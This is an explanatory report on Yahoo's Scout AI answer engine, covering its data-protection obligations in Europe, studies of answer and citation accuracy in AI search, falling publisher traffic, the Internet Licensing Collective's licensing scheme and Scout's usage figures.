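The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever they are based. The UK has its own version of the law, and Switzerland has a separate data protection act with many similar principles. Yahoo therefore took on more legal obligations when it opened the new search page to users there.

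Under the GDPR, Yahoo needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. For a feature like Memories, the most likely bases are consent, the need to provide a service the user has asked for, and a "legitimate interest" that the user's own interests don't override. Yahoo must also tell people why it uses their data, who receives it, and how long it keeps the data or how it sets that period.

The legal basis Yahoo chooses affects how Memories can work. Consent requires a clear action by the user, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. If Yahoo relied on consent, it would have to ask European users before turning Memories on. If it relied on legitimate interest, an opt-out might be enough, but Yahoo would have to show that it had weighed the benefit against the intrusion. Yahoo's list of countries is for the search page and doesn't show whether Memories is available in all of them or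 works the same way in each.

Health information has stricter protection, as does data about religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A commercial service will usually need explicit consent to use it. Yahoo promotes the app for wellness questions, and people tell chatbots a great deal about their health, so a memory feature could collect health data without anyone planning it. A note that a user takes antidepressants would almost certainly count, even if the user only asked whether it was safe to drink alcohol with them.

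Europeans can also ask Yahoo to give them a copy of their data, correct mistakes in it and, in many circumstances, erase it. These rights cover more than the Memories screen shows, and can extend to old conversations and the inferences in an advertising profile. If a person objects to Yahoo using their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, Yahoo has to stop.

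## How accurate the answers and citations are

Yahoo says Scout's answers became more accurate during the beta, but it does not appear to have published any measurement of accuracy from January or November. Before launch, it told Search Engine Land that it believed Scout's hallucination rate (how often it makes up statements) would be "very low" compared with other AI engines. Yahoo's reason was that it grounds answers in its own data, including its knowledge graph and news articles. Grounding is a reasonable basis for that prediction, but competitors ground their answers too, and Yahoo gave no hallucination rate for Scout or for them.

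Yahoo could measure the improvement fairly easily. Suppose 20% of Scout's answers contained an error in January and 15% did in November. Graders would need about 900 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At its average rate since launch, Scout produces 900 answers in under ten seconds. Grading both sets would take about 300 hours at ten minutes an answer.

### What people found when they tried Scout

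The public evidence about Scout itself comes from a few people who asked it questions and described the results. David Pierce reviewed it for The Verge in *Yahoo Scout looks like a more web-friendly take on AI search*. Search Engine Roundtable collected early reactions, including one from Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the search marketing company Moz.

| Tester | Date in 2026 | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
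| Barry Schwartz, Search Engine Land | Just before launch | How search engine optimisation works, then where to read about it | A solid explanation with citations, then a follow-up answer that lacked links |
| David Pierce | 27 January | The latest on a winter storm | A summary, local details and a forecast, with nine links |
| David Pierce | 27 January | When the Winter Olympics started | A better answer than other search engines gave |
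| Rand Fishkin | Late January | Menswear in Mexico City | Many shops that no longer exist |
| Rand Fishkin | Late January | The storm in Sicily, then a map of the damage | Plenty of good data, but no map |
| A user on X | 27 January | Three unnamed searches | Spam sites among the cited sources |
| Associated Press | 29 March | Why Yahoo faded | An answer the reporter found insightful, with links |

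Fishkin's menswear search is the most useful of these because whether a shop has closed is a matter of fact. He called the result one of "the usual llm [large language model] problems". The closed shops could have come from old pages in Bing's index or from Claude's training data, which Fast Company Middle East reports Scout can use as well as the web. Fishkin didn't list the shops or their sources, so it's impossible to say which.

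The answer to Pierce's Olympics question can also be checked. The opening ceremony was on 6 February, but the first curling matches took place two days earlier, so a good answer would probably give both dates. Pierce preferred Scout's answer to the others but did not quote any of them. For the storm, Scout, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave him similar summaries, and he mostly compared how they displayed links.

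The Associated Press question is harder to grade. Scout answered that Yahoo's history shows how a company with an early lead can disappear if it stops innovating. This is an interpretation, and a slightly odd one because Yahoo still has 700 million users. Liedtke notes that the links supported the thesis, but he doesn't report checking the individual facts behind it.

Other reviewers mostly judged the design. Near Media thought the local results were decent but said it had not tried to verify the business listings or reviews. Siegler, in *Yahoo Scouts a New UI Path for AI*, used Scout for a couple of days and liked the links throughout the text, but didn't report checking its accuracy. When Schwartz asked for sources, Scout listed some without linking to them, and Yahoo agreed that it had missed opportunities. He got the links by asking how to reach those sources.

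All of these people used a beta version. Schwartz described the new features on 10 November without testing the answers, and no independent accuracy test of the finished product appears to have come out by early December.

A few queries can prove that a fault exists, as Fishkin's did, but they can't measure how common it is. If an answer engine is wrong on one question in five, someone who tries three questions will see no mistakes about half the time. Someone who tries 30 will see none about once in 800 attempts. The choice of questions also matters, because reviewers tend to ask about subjects they know, and people post about surprising failures more readily than about routine correct answers.

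### How researchers measure an answer engine

A cited page can fail to support a true statement or support a false one. Researchers therefore split an answer into separate statements and check whether each is true, has a citation, and is supported by the cited page.

Take an invented answer about menswear shops that contains ten statements, each with at most one citation:

| Type of statement | Number | True | False |
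|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, and the page supports it | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cited, but the page doesn't support it | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No citation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Eight of the ten statements have a citation, and six of those citations support their statements. The citations are therefore 75% accurate, a figure researchers often call citation precision. Citation recall, the share of all statements that have a supporting citation, is six out of ten, or 60%. The answer is also 80% true, which neither citation figure measures.

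The false statement in the top row might be that a shop is open on Saturdays. The shop's website still lists Saturday hours, but the shop closed last year. A researcher who checks only citations would mark the statement as a success because the website supports it.

The company could raise citation precision from 75% to 100% just by removing the two bad links. Recall would stay at 60%, and the user would read the same statements. A company that reports only precision therefore leaves out the claims that have no citations.

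*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) uses a language model to label how well sources support each claim in a Google answer. A claim is clear if a source directly supports it, vague if the source is less precise, ambiguous if sources conflict, incorrect if a source contradicts it, and omitted if no source mentions it. The model is given all the pages that the answer cites, so a claim can pass even if the link beside it leads to the wrong one. This is a fair test of whether the answer has any basis in its sources, but a reader who clicks only the nearest link may find less support.

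Two judges can also disagree about the same citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three language models on unsolved biomedical questions and examined 4,649 citations to existing papers and other records. One AI judge rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong source. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%. The treatment of partial support matters far more than the choice of judge, because the first judge's ratings give an accurate share of 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too.

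### Tests of other AI search services

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major problems with accuracy.

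Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) mixes up two figures. The 45% is the share of answers with any kind of significant problem, including poor sourcing and missing context. One answer in five was seriously inaccurate, which is still a lot for a news service.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a narrower test in March 2025. Its researchers chose 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and gave eight AI search tools an extract from each one. The tools had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to *AI search engines fail accuracy test, study finds 60% error rate*, the tools gave wrong answers about 60% of the time overall, usually with confidence. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

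This task was hard for a language model because it required an exact match to a single page. It was also unusual, because most people start with a question rather than a paragraph whose source they want to find. The result is good evidence that those tools often credited the wrong page, but weak evidence of how often they would misstate a football score. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

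Chatbots did better in a more recent test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and the monitoring company NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, the testers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the questions, all with internet access. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

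The AI summaries on search pages did worse. Google's debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's result is less certain because a summary appeared for under half of the 30 questions, leaving at most 14 answers to judge. Microsoft pointed out that its AI responses were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to review the sources. Yahoo gives a similar reason, grounding, for expecting few hallucinations in Scout, but grounding was not enough in this test.

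NPR also found that the summaries failed to challenge false stories more often than ordinary search results did. It counted a page of links as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page passed if it had one good article among several bad ones. A reader who clicked one of the bad ones would still have been misinformed. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links.

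Citation results were much weaker for medical questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, containing 24,060 statements. Software called HallOumi estimated whether the cited text supported each statement. It classified 47.1% of the cited statements it could score as supported (5,735 of 12,175). Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If those also count as unsupported, the share falls to 33%.

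The same researchers graded the content of the answers against criteria written by physicians. The answers scored 54.2 out of 100 for accuracy and 39.3 when the grading also covered completeness. A patient could therefore get an answer that is correct but omits a warning, and checking the citations wouldn't reveal the omission.

Another team, at Washington University in St. Louis, also studied Google's AI Overviews and got a much better result. It found that the cited sources failed to support about one factual claim in nine, NPR reports. Medical questions may be harder than average, and researchers differ in how they divide an answer into claims and how strictly they judge support. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, but quoting either as "the error rate of AI Overviews" leaves out the questions and methods behind it.

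An error rate also looks lower when it is measured per claim than per answer. The medical overviews averaged about seven statements each. If each statement had an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, 56% of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. The real share would probably be lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Still, a service with errors in "one claim in nine" and a service with errors in "nearly half of answers" can easily be similar in quality.

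### How far the results apply to Scout

None of these studies included Scout, and the EBU and Tow Center tests took place before it launched. Some of the studies included products from Scout's two outside suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test of more than 3,100 news questions that also included products from these suppliers. In that test, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error.

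| Study | Claude tested? | Microsoft product tested? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | No | Copilot | Answer questions about news |
| Tow Center | No | Copilot | Find the source of an extract |
| NPR | Yes | Copilot and Bing summaries | Respond to false stories |
| Forum AI | Yes | No | Answer questions about news and elections |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | No | No | Answer medical questions |
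| *OpenBioRQ* | No | No | Answer unsolved research questions |

Scout relies on grounding, like the AI search services in these tests. The studies, which span well over a year, found unsupported claims in different products, languages and subjects, so it would be very surprising if Scout made none. Fishkin's example of the closed shops is consistent with these findings.

Systems that share this method can get very different results on identical questions. The Tow Center's results ranged from 37% to 94%. In *OpenBioRQ*, 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's real citations pointed to the wrong source, compared with 56.7% of GLM-5.1's, although GLM-5.1 produced only 97 real citations. Because these gaps are so wide, an average across the systems is weak evidence of how an untested service would perform.

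NPR's test is probably the closest match to Scout because it covered both Claude and Bing, but NPR didn't test them together and doesn't name the Claude model. Scout used Haiku, at least during the beta. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. This doesn't prove that those sources caused the failures, but it would be expected if a model tends to repeat the material it receives. If that is so, the quality of Bing's results and Yahoo's ranking would matter at least as much for Scout as the choice of model.

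Scout should be more accurate on share prices and sports scores than the news studies suggest, because it can use Yahoo's own data. Yahoo also publishes 30,000 licensed stories and other pieces of content a day, according to Fast Company Middle East, and these may help Scout answer news questions. Scout has no such advantage on drug interactions or menswear shops in Mexico City. Yahoo would do better to publish an accuracy figure for each subject, since a single figure would hide these differences.

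### Whether links let users catch the errors

Yahoo responds to doubts about accuracy by saying that users can see where the information came from. In its November release, carried by Editor and Publisher, Yahoo said it made links and sources more prominent than any other AI answer engine does, partly to "increase trust in the validity" of Scout's answers. In its January release, it also said that transparent sources make information easier to trust.

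Visible links help a user who already doubts an answer. If Scout gives a shop's opening hours and links to the shop's website, the user can check them in a few seconds. Pierce's test gives some support to the claim about prominence, since he thought Perplexity and Google's AI Mode hid their links behind icons or pale buttons. But ChatGPT did better than Scout on the storm query, showing a row of news links at the top of the page.

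A prominent link makes a statement look well supported whether or not the page supports it, and readers who find links reassuring may be less inclined to open them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that users miss errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. If Scout is usually right, people have less reason to check its answers and are more likely to miss the occasional mistake.

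Checking citations also takes time, which an answer engine is supposed to save. Spending two minutes on each of the nine links in Pierce's storm answer would take 18 minutes, longer than reading a couple of good news reports. Most people will check one or two claims at most. Links also can't help with uncited statements or with warnings that the answer left out.

Asking Scout to recheck its answer can be quicker than opening every page it cites. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better response when asked to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them. He was describing his experience with other tools, but Scout also accepts follow-up questions, so its users can try this. The second answer may repeat the first one's mistake, so it is still worth opening the page for questions about a medicine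 or a mortgage.

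## Links, traffic and payment for publishers

Publishers also benefit when users open the pages Scout cites, because most websites earn their money from visitors. Someone who gets the oven temperature for a lasagne from Scout has little reason to visit the cooking site that supplied it, so the site loses the chance to show that person an advertisement or sell them a subscription.

### The old exchange

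For most of the web's history, publishers let search engines copy their pages for free in return for referral traffic (visits from people who clicked a link in the results). Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the ILC, called this an "implied contract" in an interview with the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), search referrals became the main driver of publishers' revenue around the turn of the century.

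The contract was only implied, and many publishers had built their businesses on a custom that they couldn't easily enforce. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sued Google over its AI Overviews, but US judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case. He found no agreement to sell traffic to Penske, according to Rijo (2026) in *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit*.

Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone says AI has broken a "social contract" that had lasted for the internet's first 27 or 28 years. At a media industry summit in New York on 21 October 2026, he said that AI companies now use publishers' work to write answers without sending readers back, and called this an "existential issue" for publishers. *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers* (Katz, 2026) reports that Lanzone wants AI companies to restore the traffic.

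Yahoo has interests as both a publisher and the operator of an answer engine. It can lose a visitor whenever Google answers a question using a Yahoo Finance article, and Scout can take visitors from other publishers in the same way. Lanzone's complaint also helps advertise Scout, which Yahoo promotes as the answer engine that sends people on to publishers' sites.

### How Scout displays links

Scout puts highlighted links in the text of its answers, so readers can go straight from a statement to its source. Yahoo's description, reposted in beSpacific's *Yahoo Scout*, contrasts this with other AI search engines. Early testers mostly liked the links but found that Scout named some sources without linking to them.

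Yahoo claims that its links are more prominent than any other answer engine's, but this is hard to test because "prominent" can refer to a link's colour, its position, the number of links or whether the publisher's name is visible. In David Pierce's storm test, ChatGPT did better than Scout on position. A fair comparison would put the same few hundred questions to each service and count the links visible on a phone before the user scrolls. The reviews suggest that Scout provides more links than some rivals, but they don't show that its links are more prominent than those of every other answer engine.

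Yahoo also counts its own articles among the original sources. If four of the six links in an answer about Lucid Group go to Yahoo Finance, at most two can send readers to other publishers. Linking to Yahoo Finance may be reasonable, since it has the price data.

Publishers care more about visits than link design, and Yahoo's count of 3 billion answers doesn't show how many visits Scout produced. The total would be 30 million at one click per 100 answers and 300 million at ten. Yahoo could clarify this by publishing the number of visits to other companies' sites per 1,000 answers, preferably with the same figure for its ordinary results.

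### What AI answers do to clicks

The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, covering nearly 69,000 Google searches. Participants clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

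Pew didn't assign the summaries at random, so they may not account for the whole difference. Google tends to show them for questions that a line of text can answer, such as "how long does cooked rice keep", while a search for a shop's name usually leads to a click. Still, the 1% figure suggests that citations are unlikely to replace the lost visits.

People report clicking on sources more often than click records suggest. In the Reuters Institute's research, a third of users said they consistently click the source links in AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never do. Click records are better evidence than a survey, because someone who opens one page in 20 may sincerely say they click "often".

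Rijo (2026), in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%*, reports that Microsoft found its AI assistant, Copilot, reduced publishers' click-through by as much as 94%. That is the worst case, so the typical loss may have been much smaller. Scout also gets web material from Microsoft, but Yahoo designs the page and could get quite different results.

Publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft use another measure, the ratio of crawls to referrals, which they put at 1,500 to one (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case*). The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit. It isn't a count of lost readers, because crawlers may fetch a page to train a model or to check for changes, and neither would have produced a visit under the old arrangement. The ratio does show how little the publishers believe they get back for the copying.

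### Falling traffic and its other causes

The Reuters Institute published a much broader measure in January 2026, using data from Chartbeat, which tracks traffic for news sites. Google search referrals to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. But November 2024 included a US presidential election, when people search for news far more than usual. AI answers probably caused part of the fall, but the comparison can't show how much.

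Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, has reported an even larger decline. Its chief executive, Vivek Shah, told analysts on 6 November that unpaid Google referrals fell about 37% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling about 23% a year earlier. Together, the two falls cut these referrals to roughly half their earlier level. Shah said the company was "not planning on a search recovery" (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*).

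Shah also said that Ziff Davis content had appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, close to ten times the number of clicks the company received from Google Search. That ratio doesn't measure lost readers, because ordinary search results also appear far more often than people click them. Rijo notes that the comparison is imperfect and that Ziff Davis didn't disclose its total clicks.

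A publisher's Google traffic can also fall because Google changes its ranking rules, competitors publish better reviews, or fewer people are shopping for laptops. USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, had 161 million monthly unique visitors, down from 187 million a year earlier, and one type of its digital advertising, which depends on search visitors, fell 32%. The company blamed fewer search referrals, but also two things unrelated to AI answers: the loss of an advertising partner and a Google policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button.

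Figures for the whole web have a similar problem. SparkToro, an audience research company, found that visits to the top million websites fell 12.2% from 2022 to the third quarter of 2026, while the number of web users rose 24%. Visits per user therefore fell 29.2%. Rijo (2026), in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*, suggests that, besides AI answers, people may have moved to apps and the pandemic may have inflated the 2022 figure. Rijo also notes that a revision to the number of users would change the per-user result.

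Some large publishers are making up part of the loss through licensing. People Inc., the owner of PEOPLE and Allrecipes, lost 26% of its core web sessions and its digital advertising fell 8%, but its licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million, according to *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026). That money may not all come from AI companies, since magazine publishers also license their brands and articles in other ways. Small publishers rarely have such deals. John Boyden, head of partnerships at what is now the ILC, said that AI compensation for the vast majority of publishers is "effectively zero", according to *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026).

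### Really Simple Licensing

The ILC grew out of an attempt to put prices and conditions on web pages in a form that software can read. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. It works for search but gives publishers only crude control over how AI uses their pages. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee, RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard* explains that publishers who want to keep their pages out of AI summaries may also have to give up their place in ordinary search results.

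Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers set more detailed terms. A cooking site could let search engines list its recipes for free, charge an AI company each time it crawls a page and forbid AI training. It could also set different terms for schools and businesses, or for different countries. Version 1.0 lets a publisher allow its pages in search results while opting out of AI search, according to RSL Collective (2025).

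RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) lists Yahoo among the standard's first supporters in September 2025. Yahoo later helped develop version 1.0, and so helped design the terms that publishers can now set for services like Scout.

A website can use RSL to state its licensing terms without joining a collective. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* describes RSL as an update of robots.txt that adds licensing and royalty terms. Like robots.txt, it depends on crawler operators to read the file and comply with it.

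### How the ILC licence works

A publisher that posts an RSL file can also use it to join the collective, which charges no membership fee. Boyden said in April that a publisher could join one month and leave the next. Membership grew from about 1,500 earlier in the year to more than 3,000 at the November launch. The larger figure covers media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, so a company with 40 magazines may count many times.

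In a typical collective of this kind, publishers assign rights to the organisation, which licenses them as a group and distributes the royalties (News/Media Alliance, *AI Licensing 101 Handout*, 2025). The best-known examples are in music, where a radio station can buy one licence from a body such as ASCAP instead of negotiating with every songwriter. ILC members can still make their own deals with AI companies, including deals that pay better.

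Each AI company that signs up gets a blanket licence, with one agreement and one fee for the participating publishers' content. *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) reports that the licence is designed to cover billions of web pages. Publishers can choose which licences to accept, so a newspaper could accept Yahoo's but decline another company's. They can also add or withdraw particular content later.

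Yahoo's licence covers Scout's use of publishers' content in its answers. Yahoo presents the licence partly as a way to get more trusted sources, in statements quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Eric Feng said that AI answers are "only as good as the sources behind them". The licence may also reduce Yahoo's legal risk if courts decide that answer engines need permission to use the pages they retrieve.

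The ILC ties the fee to what Leeds calls "demand-side revenue", presumably the money an AI company earns from its users and advertisers. He told Guaglione that as revenue grows, "the percentage scales", so a large business would pay more and a new one could afford to start. If he meant that literally, the rate itself rises with revenue. At a fixed 5%, for example, a company earning $10 million would pay $500,000 and one earning $100 million would pay $5 million, or $10 million if its rate doubled.

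Leeds declined to say how much Yahoo pays, and Yahoo declined to be interviewed. The definition of revenue could matter as much as the rate, because 5% of Scout's revenue alone would be far less than 5% of all Yahoo Search revenue.

The ILC then needs a record of which publishers' content Scout used. A publisher can count crawler visits to its site, but those counts don't show how its pages were used afterwards. Bing could fetch an article once, and Scout could use it in 10,000 answers or in none. The record would almost certainly have to come from Yahoo's logs, perhaps with help from Microsoft.

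Leeds promises a "transparent" system with clear rules, but the launch statements don't explain how the ILC will check a licensee's count. Another group, Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), has published a standard for tracking AI companies' use of content. A common format would make records from different services easier to compare, but someone would still have to verify them.

### How the money is divided

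Under the allocation rules, a publisher's share depends on how much of its content an AI product uses and whether the product credits it. In Guaglione's example, a publisher whose page the AI uses to check a fact might receive less than the Associated Press would for an answer that displayed its detailed election results and credited it by name.

This ranks the uses but doesn't set a price for them. The ILC does not appear to have published its weights, so the payment and points in this example are invented. Yahoo pays $1,000 into a pool, and the ILC keeps $100, based on the 10% limit on its running costs that 久遠 reports. Checking a fact earns one point, retrieving a passage for the model to paraphrase earns two, and displaying a passage earns four. The points double if the source is credited.

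| Invented publisher | Uses of its content | Points per use | Total points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference site | 60,000 facts checked, no credit | 1 | 60,000 | $300 |
| Recipe site | 20,000 passages retrieved, no credit | 2 | 40,000 | $200 |
| Newspaper | 10,000 passages displayed, with credit | 8 | 80,000 | $400 |

The remaining $900 works out to half a cent per point. The newspaper gets the most money from the fewest uses because Scout displays and credits the newspaper's work. The reference site gets half a cent per use, even though its pages may have kept Scout from making thousands of mistakes.

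If Scout stopped crediting the newspaper, the newspaper's points would fall to 40,000 and its payment to about $257. Yahoo would still pay $1,000, and the $143 the newspaper lost would go to the other two publishers. Under a fixed fee like this, Yahoo would neither save money nor pay a penalty for hiding its sources.

Greater use of content by Scout also doesn't increase the pool. If Scout used all three publishers twice as much while Yahoo's fee stayed the same, their payments wouldn't change and each use would earn half as much. If a fourth publisher joined with 60,000 points, the newspaper's payment would drop from $400 to $300. New members make the licence more attractive to AI companies, but existing members gain only if that brings in enough extra money.

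Yahoo's own articles complicate how the money is divided. In April, Veseling listed Yahoo among the publishers that the collective represents. If Yahoo's pages earned points from Scout, Yahoo would get back part of its own fee, so other publishers have good reason to ask how the rules treat a licensee's own content.

### Microsoft's marketplace

Yahoo also joined the pilot of Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers offer their content to AI companies on terms they set themselves. The Reuters Institute reports that Amazon is trying a marketplace approach too.

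In a marketplace, the cooking site might ask for one cent each time an AI product uses a recipe. The site sets the price, but a buyer can choose a cheaper recipe elsewhere. Under the ILC's blanket licence, the site can't set its own price, but it gets a share whenever its recipes earn points. A publisher with exclusive reporting might do better in a marketplace, while one with thousands of useful but replaceable pages might prefer the blanket licence. ILC members may also sell through a marketplace.

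### Doubts about the collective

The ILC launched with only one named commercial licensee, and a publisher that has lost half its Google traffic won't recover it from Yahoo alone. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google has been quietly expanding its own scheme, which pays according to the value Google places on content. Leeds calls the Yahoo agreement "just the beginning". Boyden argues to other AI companies that signing one contract is more convenient than signing 100,000.

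Making it easier to license news from many publishers at once may not be enough to get AI companies to pay. Nearly the whole Danish news industry negotiates through a single collective, so buyers don't have to deal with each publisher separately. The collective has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets in their results, but OpenAI has not agreed to pay, and the collective announced a lawsuit against the company in February 2026.

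Pachal (2026) argues in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that a market for content in AI answers is forming, but the buyers set the price. Data brokers also scrape websites and resell the text, a business with estimated sales of $1 billion that returns very little to newsrooms. An AI company that can buy a copy from a broker has less reason to pay the publisher.

The ILC's supporters expect much larger sums. In April, Boyden called AI licensing a "$100 billion opportunity". On the day the ILC launched, Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue and overtake US display advertising within three years. 久遠 describes the estimate as Mather's own analysis and doesn't name a client who commissioned it.

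Mather based its figure on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model improves with more training data. Both choices make the figure a poor guide to what Scout will pay. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from coding and other work that has little to do with news articles, and scaling laws concern training, whereas Scout's licence pays for content used in answers. The figure is also an estimate of what companies could pay if collective licensing became widespread, and publishers doubt that part most.

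Enforcement is also uncertain. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for many publishers, have agreed to use RSL to validate crawlers. This could help publishers identify crawlers that haven't accepted their terms, but a company could still get the same article through a broker or an existing search index.

Publishers would have a much stronger position if courts required a licence for retrieval, but US courts have yet to settle that question. Rijo's *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (2026) describes a proposal to a judge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that AI companies could train on copied pages without permission but chatbots that fetch pages would have to obey those pages' licences. Such a ruling would help the ILC more than another thousand members would, while the opposite ruling would leave payment largely voluntary.

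Publishers are also organising outside the ILC. The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist joined more than 40 others in SPUR in October, according to Reuters' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). SPUR develops shared standards and leaves members to make their own deals. It doesn't compete directly with the ILC, but a large newspaper could follow SPUR's standards and negotiate alone, which would leave the ILC with less to sell.

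Boyden tells hesitant publishers that there is "not a lot of downside to joining". This is mostly convincing for a small site that earns nothing from AI now, because membership is free and the site can leave. The first contracts carry more risk for the industry as a whole. Brookings warns that the emerging prices and intermediaries' fees will be hard to change once they become normal. If Yahoo's undisclosed fee is low, the next AI company to negotiate will have good reason to ask for the same rate.

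## How much Scout is used, what it costs and how it earns money

Guaglione reported that the licence fee Yahoo pays publishers depends on revenue, but Yahoo doesn't publish Scout's revenue. Yahoo's count of more than 3 billion answers is the main public sign of how well Scout is doing.

### What the 3 billion figure means

Scout was in beta for 287 days, from 27 January to 10 November, so 3 billion answers averages about 10.5 million a day. The total averages 12 answers for each of Yahoo's 250 million monthly users in the United States over the whole period, or a little more than one a month.

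Some people will have used Scout every day and many will never have tried it. If a tenth of those users received all the answers, they averaged 120 each, or about three a week. Yahoo does not appear to have published Scout's monthly user numbers, which would show how many people use it.

The 250 million is also a generous base. Yahoo takes it from the measurement company Comscore's average for 2025, before Scout existed. It covers all of Yahoo's sites and includes what Comscore calls "Social Incremental", which appears to mean people who saw Yahoo's material on social networks. Those people may not have visited a page with a Scout box.

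A daily average also doesn't show whether use rose or fell. The total would be about 3 billion whether Scout's daily answers rose steadily from 1 million at launch to 20 million by November or fell steadily from 20 million to 1 million. The only public hint of a trend is from March, when Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone said in The Verge's *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone on reviving the web’s homepage* that people already using Scout were asking more questions per day. He gave no numbers, and Scout was less than two months old at the time.

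More answers don't necessarily mean more satisfied users, either, because someone who has to rephrase a question three times adds four answers to the count instead of one.

Yahoo does not appear to have defined "answer". The release that Editor and Publisher carried says Scout "delivered" the answers, which could mean only replies to typed questions or also text that Scout writes without being asked. Scout writes a lot of such text, including search and email summaries, Yahoo Finance's analysis headlines and the MyScout tiles that Yahoo updates through the day.

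These could easily change the total. Suppose 1 million people open MyScout twice a day and each time see five tiles that Scout has written. The tiles would add 10 million answers a day, almost the entire average, if Yahoo counts every tile each time it appears, but none if it counts only questions that people type or speak. Yahoo would also have to decide whether a stock summary that Scout writes once and 50,000 investors read is one answer or 50,000.

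### Scout beside its rivals

Other companies also publish usage figures, but they count different things. The companies reported the figures below themselves. The rivals' figures date from 2025, so all three companies' services have probably grown since.

| Service | Unit | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Scout | Answers | More than 3 billion, or about 10.5 million a day | January to November 2026 |
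| Perplexity | Queries | 780 million, or about 25 million a day | May 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Prompts | About 2.5 billion a day | July 2025 |
| Google AI Overviews | Monthly users | More than 2 billion | July 2025 |
| Google AI Mode | Monthly users | More than 100 million in the US and India | July 2025 |

Perplexity is the closest comparison because it is also an answer engine and a query usually produces one answer. Scout's average is about 40% of what Perplexity handled a year and a half ago. That is respectable for a new product, but Yahoo already had an audience to show Scout to, while Perplexity had to attract its own.

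At its 2025 rate, ChatGPT received 3 billion prompts about every 29 hours. Many of those were requests to draft an email or fix code, which few people would take to Scout, so the gap between ChatGPT and Scout in search alone is smaller. Google reports users, and converting that to a number of answers would require knowing how often each user sees one. Google also shows AI Overviews to people who didn't ask for them, so its "2 billion users" includes many who scrolled past them.

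Yahoo's November announcement, quoted by Schwartz, called it the third-largest search engine in the US, which is correct by the usual measure. StatCounter, a web analytics firm, put Yahoo's share of US search at roughly 3% in 2025, compared with about 85% for Google, less than 10% for Bing and about 2% for DuckDuckGo.

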